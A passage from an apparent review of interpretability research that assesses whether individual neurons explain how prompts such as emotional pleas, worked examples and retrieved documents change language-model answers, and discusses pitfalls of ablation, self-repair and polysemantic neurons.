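Changing the neurons produces angry text whichever of these they respond to, so the distinction hardly matters for explaining how a model expresses an emotion on request. But these results don't explain why a plea might help a model solve a problem. Wang and colleagues judged the tone of replies, and Zheng and colleagues tested whether the model could label the emotion in a sentence. Neither study added a plea to an unrelated task and measured the neurons behind a change in accuracy.

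The closest evidence is that emotion directions can affect a model's choices as well as its tone. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude which of two activities it would prefer. Adding the "blissful" direction to the model's activations at the description of an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303. The ratings used the Elo system from chess, in which a 200-point lead means winning about three comparisons out of four. No one has yet shown that a remark about someone's career changes activity along these directions enough to affect a calculation, or that the effect would be an improvement.

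A direct test would use questions on which the emotional plea reliably changes the model's accuracy, and compare the plea with a neutral sentence of the same length, such as one about the weather. Replacing the activations of emotion-related neurons, with matched controls, would then show whether the plea's effect on accuracy depends on the change in those neurons. If it doesn't, the plea might work in an unemotional way, such as by hinting that the model should check its answer.

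## Do examples in the prompt act through particular neurons?

Solved examples can change a model's answers far more than a role or an emotional plea does, so an explanation based on neurons must account for a larger effect. One study of examples also replaced the activations of individual neurons, a test that the studies of roles and emotional pleas did not include. Its result is easier to understand in light of earlier work on neurons whose activity predicts the answer to a task.

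### Skill neurons

In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) studied RoBERTa-base, a small model that fills in missing words. They used prompt tuning rather than worked examples. In prompt tuning, an algorithm adjusts a few vectors placed in front of the input until the model does a task well, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

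For a task with two labels, such as positive and negative film reviews, they recorded each neuron's activation at one of these prompt vectors and averaged it over the training inputs. If a neuron's activation on a new review was above its average, they counted this as a prediction of "positive", and otherwise as a prediction of "negative". The neuron's score was

$$\text{Pred}_j=\max(\text{Acc}_j,\;1-\text{Acc}_j)$$

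where $\text{Acc}_j$ is the share of correct predictions. Taking the larger of the two numbers gives a high score to neurons that are reliably low on positive reviews as well as to those that are reliably high. Wang, Wen and colleagues kept the best prompt vector for each neuron, averaged over five separately trained prompts, and called the neurons with the highest scores skill neurons.

On one set of film reviews, the best single neuron predicted the label correctly 91.6% of the time, compared with 91.8% for the whole model. Adding random noise to the activations of skill neurons lowered accuracy much more than adding it to random neurons. Noise in neurons selected for one sentiment task also hurt performance on another sentiment task more than noise in neurons selected for unrelated tasks. This test is fairer than Rai and Yao's because every neuron received noise of the same strength, regardless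 of its activation.

Skill neurons were also present without prompt training. With an ordinary written prompt, the best neuron predicted the film review labels with 83.3% accuracy, compared with 52.8% in a copy of the model with random weights. Wang, Wen and colleagues concluded that the neurons acquire their role when the model first learns from text, and that prompt tuning only makes them easier to find. Ackermann and Ohmer replicated the finding in RoBERTa and extended it to T5 in *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning* (2023).

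But a skill neuron may have nothing to do with why a prompt works. The score compares a neuron's activations on different inputs under the same prompt, so it doesn't measure the effect of changing the prompt. If a neuron's activation were 2 on every positive review and 1 on every negative one, whatever the prompt, it would get a perfect score, but it couldn't explain why one prompt gives better answers than another.

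### Better answers from the same number of neurons

Two papers from 2024 examined how solved examples in the prompt affect neurons. In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues gave BLOOMZ-7B, a multilingual model, an English text containing an altered fact, then asked about that fact in another language. The prompt included zero, two, four or six examples. For each question and its translations, they sorted neurons by whether they were active at the last token in all ten languages, several, only one or none. More examples led to better answers, but the share of neurons in each group stayed almost the same.

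This is evidence against the idea that examples work by activating more neurons. It doesn't rule out an effect on particular neurons, because the shares, like a sparsity score, can stay the same while the neurons change. Wang, Haddow and colleagues raise this possibility. They found that almost no neuron stayed in the same group for every test question, so the groups' members can change a lot. They also counted any activation above zero as active, so they would have missed a rise from 0.5 to 5.

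Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, defined skill neurons by their influence on the answer. They estimated how quickly each option's probability changes as a neuron's activation increases, and called this the neuron's gradient. They looked for neurons whose gradient was consistently highest, or lowest, for the correct option. To test whether these neurons depend on the prompt, they had Llama 2 7B judge whether one sentence paraphrases another. They wrote 12 prompts that differed in their instructions, examples or answer tokens, selected 32 neurons with one prompt, and used them to predict the correct answers under the others.

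The neurons predicted the answers almost as accurately when the instructions or examples changed, but much less accurately when the answer tokens changed, for instance from "yes" and "no" to "a" and "b". A neuron for recognising paraphrases shouldn't depend on which words stand for the answers, so these neurons seem to be tied at least partly to particular output words.

Some of this dependence follows from the definition. A neuron whose output vector raises the logit of "yes" need not raise the logit of "b". Wang, Wen and colleagues selected neurons by activity and found much more stable results. When they trained prompts with different random words as labels, the neuron rankings had an average correlation of 0.87. A neuron's activity can thus carry the same information whatever the labels are called, even if its direct influence on the labels changes.

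The paraphrase task also shows that neurons can predict the answer without having much effect on the model's choice. Without examples, Llama 2 7B chose the correct option 50.0% of the time, no better than guessing, while a majority vote of neurons selected by their gradients was right 79.2% of the time. With examples, the model scored 52.4% and the neurons 82.1%. The model therefore contained the information needed for the right answer but made almost no use of it, and adding examples hardly helped.

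Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga also report that examples made the gradients 5.36 times larger on average over 22 tasks, which they take as a sign that examples "effectively activate skill neurons". However, gradients of a probability depend on the probability itself. If a neuron adds $c$ to one answer's logit for each unit of activation and leaves the other logits alone, the gradient is

$$\frac{dp}{da}=c\,p\,(1-p)$$

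A neuron's gradient is about $0.01c$ when the answer token's probability is 1% and $0.25c$ when it is 50%, roughly 25 times as much. Examples show the model which answer tokens to use, and this alone could raise the probability of those tokens and therefore the gradient of every neuron. Measuring the gradients of the logits instead would remove this effect.

### Examples that teach a false rule

Li and colleagues also tested whether the changes in the neurons they ranked in Qwen3-4B Base affect the model's answer. Their benchmark contains 700 false theories from seven subjects, with five questions on each. In one prompt, a user claims that a moving object has a "motion force" equal to its mass times its final velocity, divided by the time. Three solved examples apply this formula. The prompt then asks for the actual average net force on a 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per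 second in 3 seconds. The correct answer is 8 newtons, because force depends on the change in velocity, but the false rule gives 24.

Qwen3-4B Base gave the correct answer to 20.6% of the questions and the false rule's answer to 53.9%. Much larger models also gave the false rule's answer. Among replies that gave one of these two answers, GPT-5.6 Sol was correct 55.1% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 13.6%.

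The examples have a large influence. Across the Qwen3 base models, removing them raised the share of correct answers, counted in the same way, by an average of 29.83 percentage points. Removing the user's statement but keeping the examples raised it by 7.53 points, and removing both raised it by 43.82, more than the sum of the separate effects. This is probably because either part is often enough to convey the rule. In the force question, for instance, the statement gives the formula. The examples must therefore do something besides teach the rule, such as make it more convincing or show the model that it should reply with a bare number.

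To look for neurons behind this influence, Li and colleagues took one question from each theory and dropped five because there was no clear first token where the correct and false answers differed. They used 486 of the remaining questions to select neurons by the criteria described earlier, choosing late-layer neurons that the examples made more active and that directly favoured the false answer. They kept the other 209 questions for the test.

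For the test, they ran the model on the full prompt, with the examples, and stopped just before the token at which the two answers diverge. At that position, they replaced the selected neurons' activations with their values from the same prompt without the examples. They measured how much this raised the correct token's logit relative to the false one's. As controls, they built five random sets of neurons for each selected set, drawn from the same layers and with a similar standardised change. The shifts are in logits:

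| Neurons replaced | Mean shift towards the correct answer | Standard error | Range of the five control sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.035 | −0.005 to 0.006 |
| 20 | 0.047 | 0.035 | 0.001 to 0.012 |
| 50 | 0.069 | 0.036 | −0.020 to 0.011 |

### How strong is this evidence?

This design is better than zeroing because it undoes only the change that the examples caused. All three selected sets also had a larger effect than any of their control sets.

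The effect is very small, though, and may not be real. The shifts are only 0.7, 1.3 and 1.9 standard errors from zero. For 50 neurons, a 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.002 to 0.140. The steady rise from 5 to 50 neurons is weak evidence because the sets are nested, so the same five neurons contribute to all three results. Five control sets are also too few for a convincing comparison, because a selected set no different from the controls would still have the largest effect about one time in six. Huang's 1,000 random sets of attention heads allowed a much stricter test.

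Even a shift of 0.069 logits would hardly affect the answers. If the model's probability were split between the correct and the false token, the shift would raise the correct token's share from 50% to 51.7%, or from 5% to 5.3%.

The effects on individual questions may be larger than the average. With 209 questions, a standard error of 0.035 implies a standard deviation of about 0.5 logits, many times the mean shift. Replacing the neurons therefore moved the model noticeably towards the correct answer on some questions and away from it on others. The standard deviation is also almost the same for 5 neurons as for 50, so most of the variation probably comes from the top five. The top-ranked neuron is the most likely source, since its response to the examples was so inconsistent during selection. It could matter for some theories and not for others, and results for each subject might show this.

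The ranking also predicted the size of the effect poorly. The three highest-ranked neurons had a combined direct attribution of −1.15. If attribution were measured in true logits, undoing their change should have raised the correct answer's lead by about 1.15 on the selection questions. But replacing five neurons raised it by only 0.024 on the test questions. The gap probably arises partly because the attribution formula omits a normalisation step and partly because effects usually shrink on new questions.

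Li and colleagues describe their results as consistent with a "partially concentrated late-layer pathway" and say that other neurons may also be involved. Even this cautious description goes further than their evidence supports. They searched only 12 late layers, and prompts generally change activations more in later layers, so it isn't surprising that the highest-ranked neurons were in the last three. The evidence for concentration would be stronger if a few neurons accounted for much of the combined effect of all 116,736 neurons in those layers, which could be measured by replacing them all at once.

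### Why logits can't be divided by percentage points

Comparing the shift of 0.069 logits with the 29.83 points gained by removing the examples cannot show what share of the effect the neurons explain, because the same shift in logits can change many answers or none. If the false token led by 0.05 logits on each of 100 questions, a shift of 0.069 would put the correct token ahead on all of them and raise accuracy by up to 100 points. If the false token led by 1 logit on every question, the same shift would change no answers.

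The two figures also come from different experiments. The gain of 29.83 points is an average over models of several sizes and is based on complete replies, while the shift comes from one model and a single token of each answer.

A meaningful share would measure both effects in logits on the same questions:

$$\text{share}=\frac{M_{\text{replaced}}-M_{\text{full}}}{M_{\text{no examples}}-M_{\text{full}}}$$

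$M$ is the correct token's lead over the false one, so the numerator is the shift in the table. The denominator is how much the lead changes when the examples are removed. Li and colleagues don't report this change, though they could probably calculate it because they ran both prompts to obtain the activations. If removing the examples raised the lead by 2 logits, the 50 neurons would account for about 3% of the effect, compared with about 35% if it raised the lead by only 0.2 logits.

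Li and colleagues also didn't report the opposite replacement, in which activations from the full prompt are put into the run without examples. This would test whether the change in these neurons is enough to produce any part of the effect.

### Neurons that respond to useful documents

Many systems search a collection of documents and put the results in the prompt before the question. Like examples, these documents can help or mislead. In *SCoNE*, Kim and Park (2026) looked for neurons that respond to helpful documents. They tested Llama 3 8B Instruct on 100 questions, each with two documents that support the answer and eight distracting ones. For each neuron, they measured how much the change in activation from adding documents to the question contributed to the probability of the correct answer. They selected neurons whose contribution was large and varied from question to question. The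 second criterion was meant to exclude neurons that respond to any document.

The model has 458,752 neurons. Multiplying the weights of just five selected ones by 7 raised average accuracy on seven question sets from 55.1% to 58.9%. On HotpotQA, the source of the 100 questions, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 52.3%. Boosting five random neurons instead left it between 46.5% and 46.7% in all five attempts. This is good evidence that the selected neurons can influence the answers.

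The size of the improvement is less certain. Kim and Park counted an answer as correct if the right phrase appeared anywhere in the reply, so a model could score higher just by writing longer replies. When GPT-5-mini graded the replies instead, the gain on HotpotQA fell from 5.7 to 2.3 percentage points. Accuracy also rose from 15.2% to 19.6% on HotpotQA questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer, so better use of supporting documents can't explain the whole improvement.

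Kim and Park then tested whether the neurons track the quality of the documents. On 5,000 new questions, they recorded each neuron just before the model answered, with two supporting documents, with one of each kind, and with two distracting ones. If a neuron tracks the evidence, its average activation with the mixed pair should fall between the other two averages:

| Neuron | Two supporting | One of each | Two distracting |
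|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 30, neuron 3382 | 6.870 | 6.392 | 5.900 |
| Layer 27, neuron 8140 | −3.380 | −3.430 | −3.495 |
| Layer 13, neuron 2158 | −1.563 | −1.412 | −1.176 |
| Layer 30, neuron 5035 | 0.187 | 0.168 | 0.164 |
| Layer 21, neuron 12666 | −0.153 | −0.123 | −0.124 |

Four of the five neurons follow the expected order, and a smaller sample of 1,000 questions gave almost the same averages. Three of the five have negative averages, so counting only positive activations as active would probably have missed them.

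A graded test is better than a comparison of two conditions because it is harder to pass, but this one has no control. If each document adds something to a neuron's activation, the mixed pair will fall in the middle for any neuron that responds differently to the two kinds of document. The neuron could be responding to something as simple as how many words a document shares with the question. Running the test on random neurons would show how common the pattern is.

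The boost is also much larger than the change the documents cause. Replacing two distracting documents with two supporting ones raises the most active neuron's average activation from 5.9 to 6.9. If multiplying its weights by 7 makes its output seven times as strong, the effect is like raising its activation to 48 with supporting documents and 41 with distracting ones. The higher accuracy shows that a very strong version of this neuron helps the model, but it doesn't show that the natural difference of 1 helps. To test that difference, Kim and Park could replace the neuron's activation under supporting documents with its value under distracting ones, as Li and colleagues did with examples.

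These studies all searched only feed-forward neurons. Such neurons process each token separately, so attention heads must carry whatever the model takes from an example to the token where it answers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues described one kind, induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. A head's output goes straight into the residual stream and can affect the answer without passing through any neuron, so these searches would miss that contribution.

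## When does ablation misjudge what a neuron does?

Ablation measures how much worse a model performs without a neuron. This is a reliable sign of what the neuron does only if the rest of the model works as it did before and the damage is specific to the behaviour being studied. Both conditions often fail. An important neuron can look unimportant when the rest of the model compensates for its loss. If only one task is tested, a neuron that every task needs can also look specific to that task.

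### Two neurons that are each enough

Suppose a model's correct answer leads by 2 logits when neuron A, neuron B or both are active, and trails by 1 logit when neither is. This can happen if later layers respond no more strongly to both neurons than to one.

| Neurons zeroed | Correct answer's lead | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | |
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 |
| A and B | −1 | 3 |

Ablating one neuron at a time would put A and B at the bottom of any ranking, although together they decide the answer.

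When either of two neurons, A or B, is enough to produce an effect, ablation can badly distort a comparison between prompts. If a direct prompt activates only A and a chain-of-thought prompt activates both, zeroing A removes 3 logits under the direct prompt but none under the chain-of-thought prompt, where B still supplies them. A then looks like a neuron for direct answers, although it does the same thing under both prompts. Activation replacement can also fail if the direct prompt activates neither neuron, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's logic-gate example, because resetting only A or only B to its direct-prompt value has no effect under the chain-of-thought prompt. Zeroing both neurons together under each prompt would expose the error in either case.

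Researchers can't test every pair of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, because there are about 105 billion pairs. They need less computation to keep one neuron, A, at zero and measure the effect of zeroing each of the others again. If the effect of zeroing neuron B rises from 0 to 3 logits when A is off, B can replace A.

### Enough for a prediction but not needed for it

Redundancy also appears in a model designed to be easy to study. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories. Each feed-forward layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight largest activations at each token can be above zero. For 16 prompts, they searched for small sets of neurons that support the model's next word, and gave each set two scores:

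$$F=\frac{P(\text{word, all other neurons zeroed})}{P(\text{word, nothing zeroed})},\qquad C=\frac{P(\text{word, the set zeroed})}{P(\text{word, nothing zeroed})}$$

They call $F$ faithfulness and $C$ completeness. A perfect set has $F = 1$ and $C = 0$, as in Arora and colleagues' test.

| Next word | Neurons in the set | F | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| table | 19 | 0.961 | 0.008 |
| eat | 11 | 0.956 | 0.198 |
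| read | 10 | 0.961 | 0.596 |
| mirror | 3 | 0.961 | 0.905 |

After "She brushed her hair and looked in the", the model gives "mirror" a probability of 99.9%. Three neurons are enough to preserve 96% of that probability, but zeroing the same three still leaves more than 90% of it. Korznikov and colleagues see this as a sign of redundant pathways.

Using probabilities exaggerates the redundancy, though. Removing the three neurons lowers the odds in favour of "mirror" from about 1,000 to 1 to about 9 to 1. On the logarithmic scale that logits use, the odds fall from 6.9 to 2.2, a loss of about two thirds. Other pathways can support the prediction, but the three neurons matter more than a $C$ of 0.905 suggests.

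The random control is also weak. Zeroing 11 random neurons left the probability of "eat" almost unchanged ($C$ of about 0.998), but about 99.9% of neurons in each layer are already zero at any given token. Neurons chosen at random from those active on the prompt would be a fairer control.

The smallest set of neurons that preserves a model's answer can be only one of several pathways that produce it. If researchers compared two prompts only by the size of this set, and found three neurons under one prompt and 49 under the other, they might wrongly conclude that the first prompt simplifies the computation. They would catch this mistake if they also zeroed each set and measured the loss in logits.

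### Later components that compensate

A and B were both active before the ablation. In other cases, a later component changes its output after an earlier one is ablated, partly making up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how later layers compensate for an ablated layer in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model that was completing factual statements. They measured each layer's importance by direct attribution, which counts only the layer's direct contribution to the output, and by ablation, which also disturbs later layers. They therefore expected ablation to show the larger effect, but for most layers and prompts it showed a smaller one. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more than usual. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the model's top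 choice, lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and would have been an obvious explanation for the compensation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several models on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect that remains after the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 logits to the correct token and ablating it lowers that token's logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

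They found two mechanisms. The first is the normalisation step before the final matrix, which divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so $S$ falls to a smaller value $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct}$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head adds 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the logit by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. This drop is more than a third smaller than the expected 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this effect offsets 30% of a head's direct contribution on the tokens where the head contributes most. They suggest holding $S$ fixed during an ablation, or at least not replacing activations with zeros,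 which can change $S$ the most.

In the second mechanism, feed-forward neurons erase part of what an earlier component wrote. Suppose an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the early component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. A few neurons accounted for much of this compensation on any given token, but they differed between prompts. For one head, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the compensation on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

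Compensation may therefore be stronger under one prompt than under another. Suppose a neuron adds 1 logit under both prompts, and later components compensate for 0.7 of its loss under the chain-of-thought prompt but only 0.2 under the direct prompt. Ablation then lowers the logit by 0.3 under the chain-of-thought prompt and by 0.8 under the direct prompt. The neuron would look less important for chain-of-thought answers, although it contributes the same amount under both prompts. Researchers can detect this by repeating the ablation with $S$ and all later components frozen at their normal values.

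### Backups or counterweights?

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda thought unlikely. They say that the components that seem to compensate for an ablation, which they call counterweights, were already opposing the ablated component, and that the ablation only releases this opposition.

To tell a counterweight from a backup that switches on when something is missing, they needed to vary the size of the disturbance. They gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single fact, and asked whether each was true. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, they set it to

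$$a(\lambda)=\frac{a+a'}{2}+\lambda\,\frac{a-a'}{2}$$

The dose $\lambda$ is 1 when the neuron keeps its normal value and −1 when it takes its partner's value. At 0, its value is halfway between the two and carries no information about which statement the model is reading.

In each model, one or two core neurons had a large influence on the verdict. Moving these neurons to a dose of −1 lowered the correct verdict's lead by between 52.7% and 56.6%. This swap removes the neurons' information and also makes them support the wrong verdict. Removing the information alone, at a dose of 0, would probably lower the lead by about half as much.

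Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much later units contributed to the correct verdict's lead at each dose. A backup's contribution should stay flat until the core's signal is weak enough, then rise. Instead, most contributions followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

$E_r$ is the contribution of unit $r$, $\text{own}_r$ is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and $\gamma_r$ is the slope. A negative slope means the unit works against the core's signal (a counterweight), and a positive one means it passes the signal on (a relay). Of 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each unit's range.

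One neuron in Gemma 2 9B lowered the correct verdict's lead by about 2.1 logits in the normal run, summed over the two statements, and raised it by about 1.1 at a dose of −1. Normalisation can't cause such a reversal, because dividing by a positive number never changes a sign. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the changes they checked. The earlier figure of 30% is compatible with this estimate because it came from ablating attention heads on ordinary text, and swapping one or two neurons between natural values probably changes the length of the stream less.

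They repeated the test on a well-known task in GPT-2 Small, completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier work had labelled some of the model's attention heads as backups. Of the ten heads that the intervention could reach, seven followed the straight-line rule, and all seven were counterweights. One had a much steeper slope than the others, at −0.886 compared with −0.127 for the next steepest.

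The account also suggests that self-repair looked so noisy because researchers using these methods apply different doses without choosing them. Suppose a neuron is at 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one. Replacing its activation with the average, 5, gives a dose of 0. Zeroing it gives a dose of −5 on the true statement and +5 on the false one, far outside the normal range in opposite directions. Using a value from a random statement gives a dose near 1, which changes nothing, or near −1, which is a full swap.

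If Ahmad and colleagues are right, ablation is less misleading than it seemed. In the erasure example, a later neuron subtracts $0.7x$ whenever the early component adds $x$. The early component's net effect in the intact model is therefore $0.3x$, which ablation measures correctly and direct attribution overstates. Ablation would understate the component's importance only if the later neuron switched on specifically to replace it. Rushing and Nanda had already found that erasure neurons offset the early component's output in the intact model. The new evidence extends this finding to most of the units tested and to heads once thought to be backups.

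The evidence covers a single answer token, though, and the main experiments use one true-or-false task. Ahmad and colleagues chose neurons whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for other neurons. They also tested the fitted lines at doses between those used to fit them, and most smooth responses are approximately linear over a short range. They acknowledge that they haven't ruled out true backups elsewhere.

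A prompt can change the dose that zeroing a neuron gives without changing what the neuron does. If a chain-of-thought prompt shifts the example neuron's values from 6 and 4 to 3 and 1, the neuron distinguishes the two statements as well as before, but zeroing it now gives doses of −2 and +2, so it may seem less important under that prompt. Applying the same doses under both prompts and comparing the slopes would avoid this error. Researchers could also define the scale by prompt, with the neuron's value under the chain-of-thought prompt at 1 and its value under the direct prompt at −1, and measure how later neurons respond in between.

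### Neurons that change confidence

Some neurons affect the output almost entirely through the normalisation step. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies last-layer neurons that have large output weights but hardly change any logit directly. In GPT-2 Small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, and the final matrix maps about a dozen directions in it to nearly zero. These neurons write almost exclusively to those directions. This makes the residual vector longer, so the normalisation step divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink together.

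With only two possible answers, a lead of 4 logits gives the leading answer a probability of 98%. If the divisor doubles, the lead falls to 2 logits and the probability to 88%, but the same answer is still the more likely one.

Direct attribution omits the normalisation step, so it gives such a neuron a score near zero. To detect the missing effect, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once letting the normalisation divisor change and once holding it fixed. For 100 random neurons, the effect on the model's prediction error was about the same in both cases. For six of the suspected confidence neurons, the effect was much smaller with the divisor fixed. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in several other models, including Llama 2 7B.

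A prompt that makes a model more certain of its answers could work partly through these neurons. A study that ranked neurons by direct attribution would discard them, and one that scored ablations by accuracy could also miss them, because ablating them usually leaves the most likely token unchanged. These neurons can also distort the results for other neurons. Suppose a neuron has the same activation under two prompts, but the divisor is twice as large under the second. If the neuron adds 1 logit under the first prompt, it adds only 0.5 under the second. Researchers should compare frozen and free divisors under both prompts, and measure the model's confidence as well as its accuracy.

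### Important for one task, or for all of them?

Neurons whose ablation seriously damages one task may matter just as much to other tasks. Li and Subramani tested this by ablating each task's set of units, or circuit, while the model did the other tasks. A circuit contained the units that ranked in the top 10% by estimated effect in at least half of the task's examples. The units were individual neurons in one version of the test and larger components (attention heads and whole feed-forward layers) in the other.

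| | Heads and layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's top 10% of units that belong to the task's set | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating the task's own set instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The larger components recur from example to example, but mostly because every task depends on them. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were feed-forward layers. Disabling a whole layer under one prompt could therefore easily produce an effect that has nothing to do with the prompt.

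The neuron sets are far more specific, but they leave out nearly all the neurons that seem important for any single example. They also depend on the selection method. For the same task, an average of only 16% of the neurons selected by at least one of two methods were selected by both.

If researchers select neurons separately for a direct and a chain-of-thought prompt, a small overlap between the two sets may reflect an unstable selection. They should first split the questions in half, select neurons from each half under the same prompt, and measure how much those sets overlap. They should then ablate each prompt's set under both prompts. The differences may be much smaller than 29.4 points, because two prompts for the same question are more alike than addition and a science exam.

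### Nine "hallucination neurons"

A weak random control can also make neurons look specific. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) re-tested a 2025 claim that a tiny group of neurons predicts and influences a model's false answers. They asked Gemma 3 4B each question ten times and kept the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. They trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart using as few of the model's 348,160 neurons as possible. On a set of trivia questions, the classifier chose nine neurons. Given one question of each kind, it told which was which 81% of the time.

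Cavus and colleagues then changed the activations of these neurons and measured accuracy on 500 other questions. They did the same with seven neurons in MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the model, using biomedical questions:

| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| Selected neurons zeroed | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| Selected neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 48.2% | 50.4% |

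In Gemma, zeroing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, while zeroing random neurons lowered it by 1.4. The 1.0-point difference is five questions out of 500. In MedGemma, zeroing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as zeroing the selected ones lowered it.

Cavus and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons have a significantly larger effect than random neurons (p < 0.001 for Gemma and p = 0.026 for MedGemma). But those tests compare the model with its selected neurons zeroed to the unchanged model. Showing that the selected neurons matter more than random ones would require comparing them directly with many random sets. Zeroing and doubling the neurons both lowered accuracy, as general damage to the model might, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't check whether its other abilities suffered.

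Cavus and colleagues' checks on the selection itself are more informative. Across three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron outside the selected set. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, a classifier limited to a few neurons chooses among them more or less arbitrarily. They also repeated the selection on resampled data, and the selected sets overlapped by only 45% to 69% on average. They conclude that the neurons can help detect false answers but are not the unique location of a mechanism. Such a classifier could select different neurons under two prompts even if the prompts affected the model identically, so researchers should first resample under one prompt to measure how much the selection varies.

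The correlated neurons could also make a real effect look small. Zeroing nine neurons leaves the neurons correlated with them active, and if those carry the same information, accuracy may hardly fall, as when only A or only B was off. Zeroing whole groups of correlated neurons, and comparing the result with zeroing random groups of the same size and activity, would show whether the effect is small because the neurons matter little or because others can replace them.

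## Is the single neuron the right unit of explanation?

Measuring or ablating a single neuron is most informative when that neuron has one function. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so a change in their activation can have several explanations. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) gives the example of neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, which GPT-4o linked to words such as "calculate", to the # sign that opens a comment in Python code, and to unfinished code. If a chain-of-thought prompt raised this neuron's activation, any of these could be the reason.

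### Two neurons, three features

Researchers usually explain polysemantic neurons by superposition. A layer can represent more features of a text than it has neurons if it stores them in overlapping directions. Suppose a layer with only two neurons, A and B, represents whether a text contains arithmetic, French or code. Each feature has its own pair of activations, and later layers detect a feature by taking the dot product of the current activations with that pair. The last three columns show the resulting score when the text contains only that feature:

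| Feature | Neuron A | Neuron B | Score, nothing zeroed | Score, A zeroed | Score, B zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| French | −0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Code | −0.5 | −0.87 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

When a text contains only French, the scores for arithmetic and code are −0.5, and later layers can filter out negative scores. When it contains both French and arithmetic, those two features score only 0.5 each. The scheme therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together.

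Zeroing neuron A removes arithmetic and weakens the other two features. Zeroing neuron B leaves arithmetic intact, but French and code then produce the same activations (−0.5 on A and 0 on B), so later layers can't distinguish them. No single-neuron ablation affects French alone.

Recordings can mislead in the same way. Neuron A is most active on arithmetic, so a researcher might label it an arithmetic neuron. If a new prompt adds code to a text that contains no arithmetic, neuron A's activation falls from 0 to −0.5, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the prompt suppresses arithmetic.

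### What the most activating texts leave out

The usual way to interpret a neuron is to read the texts that activate it most. In *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, Foote (2024) collected up to 100 texts for each neuron in GPT-2 Small that reached at least 75% of its maximum activation. Foote multiplied each coordinate of the neuron's input vector by the matching input weight to find what each coordinate contributed, then grouped the texts by these products. The texts for one neuron in layer 7 formed six groups with different meanings. For another neuron, texts with its main meaning outnumbered those with a rarer one by almost 50 to 1. Someone who read 20 of those texts at random would miss the rarer meaning about two times in three.

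In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described a related problem in BERT, which they called an interpretability illusion. As Foote summarises it, the texts that activate a neuron most strongly suggest a simple explanation, but texts that activate it less strongly reveal many other behaviours.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Gemma 3 4B. It uses an automated test of how easily the texts that activate a unit can be told apart from other texts. On the most activating texts, neurons scored about as well as features learned by a separate network. When the texts came from the whole range of activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably further than the features' scores.

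In prompting studies, a prompt may change a neuron's activation at levels well below its maximum, where a label based on its highest activations may not apply. Suppose a neuron reaches 20 on legal citations, and a chain-of-thought prompt raises it from 0.5 to 1.5 on maths problems. The label "legal citations" may be accurate at 20 but irrelevant to the increase on maths problems.

### Several descriptions for one neuron

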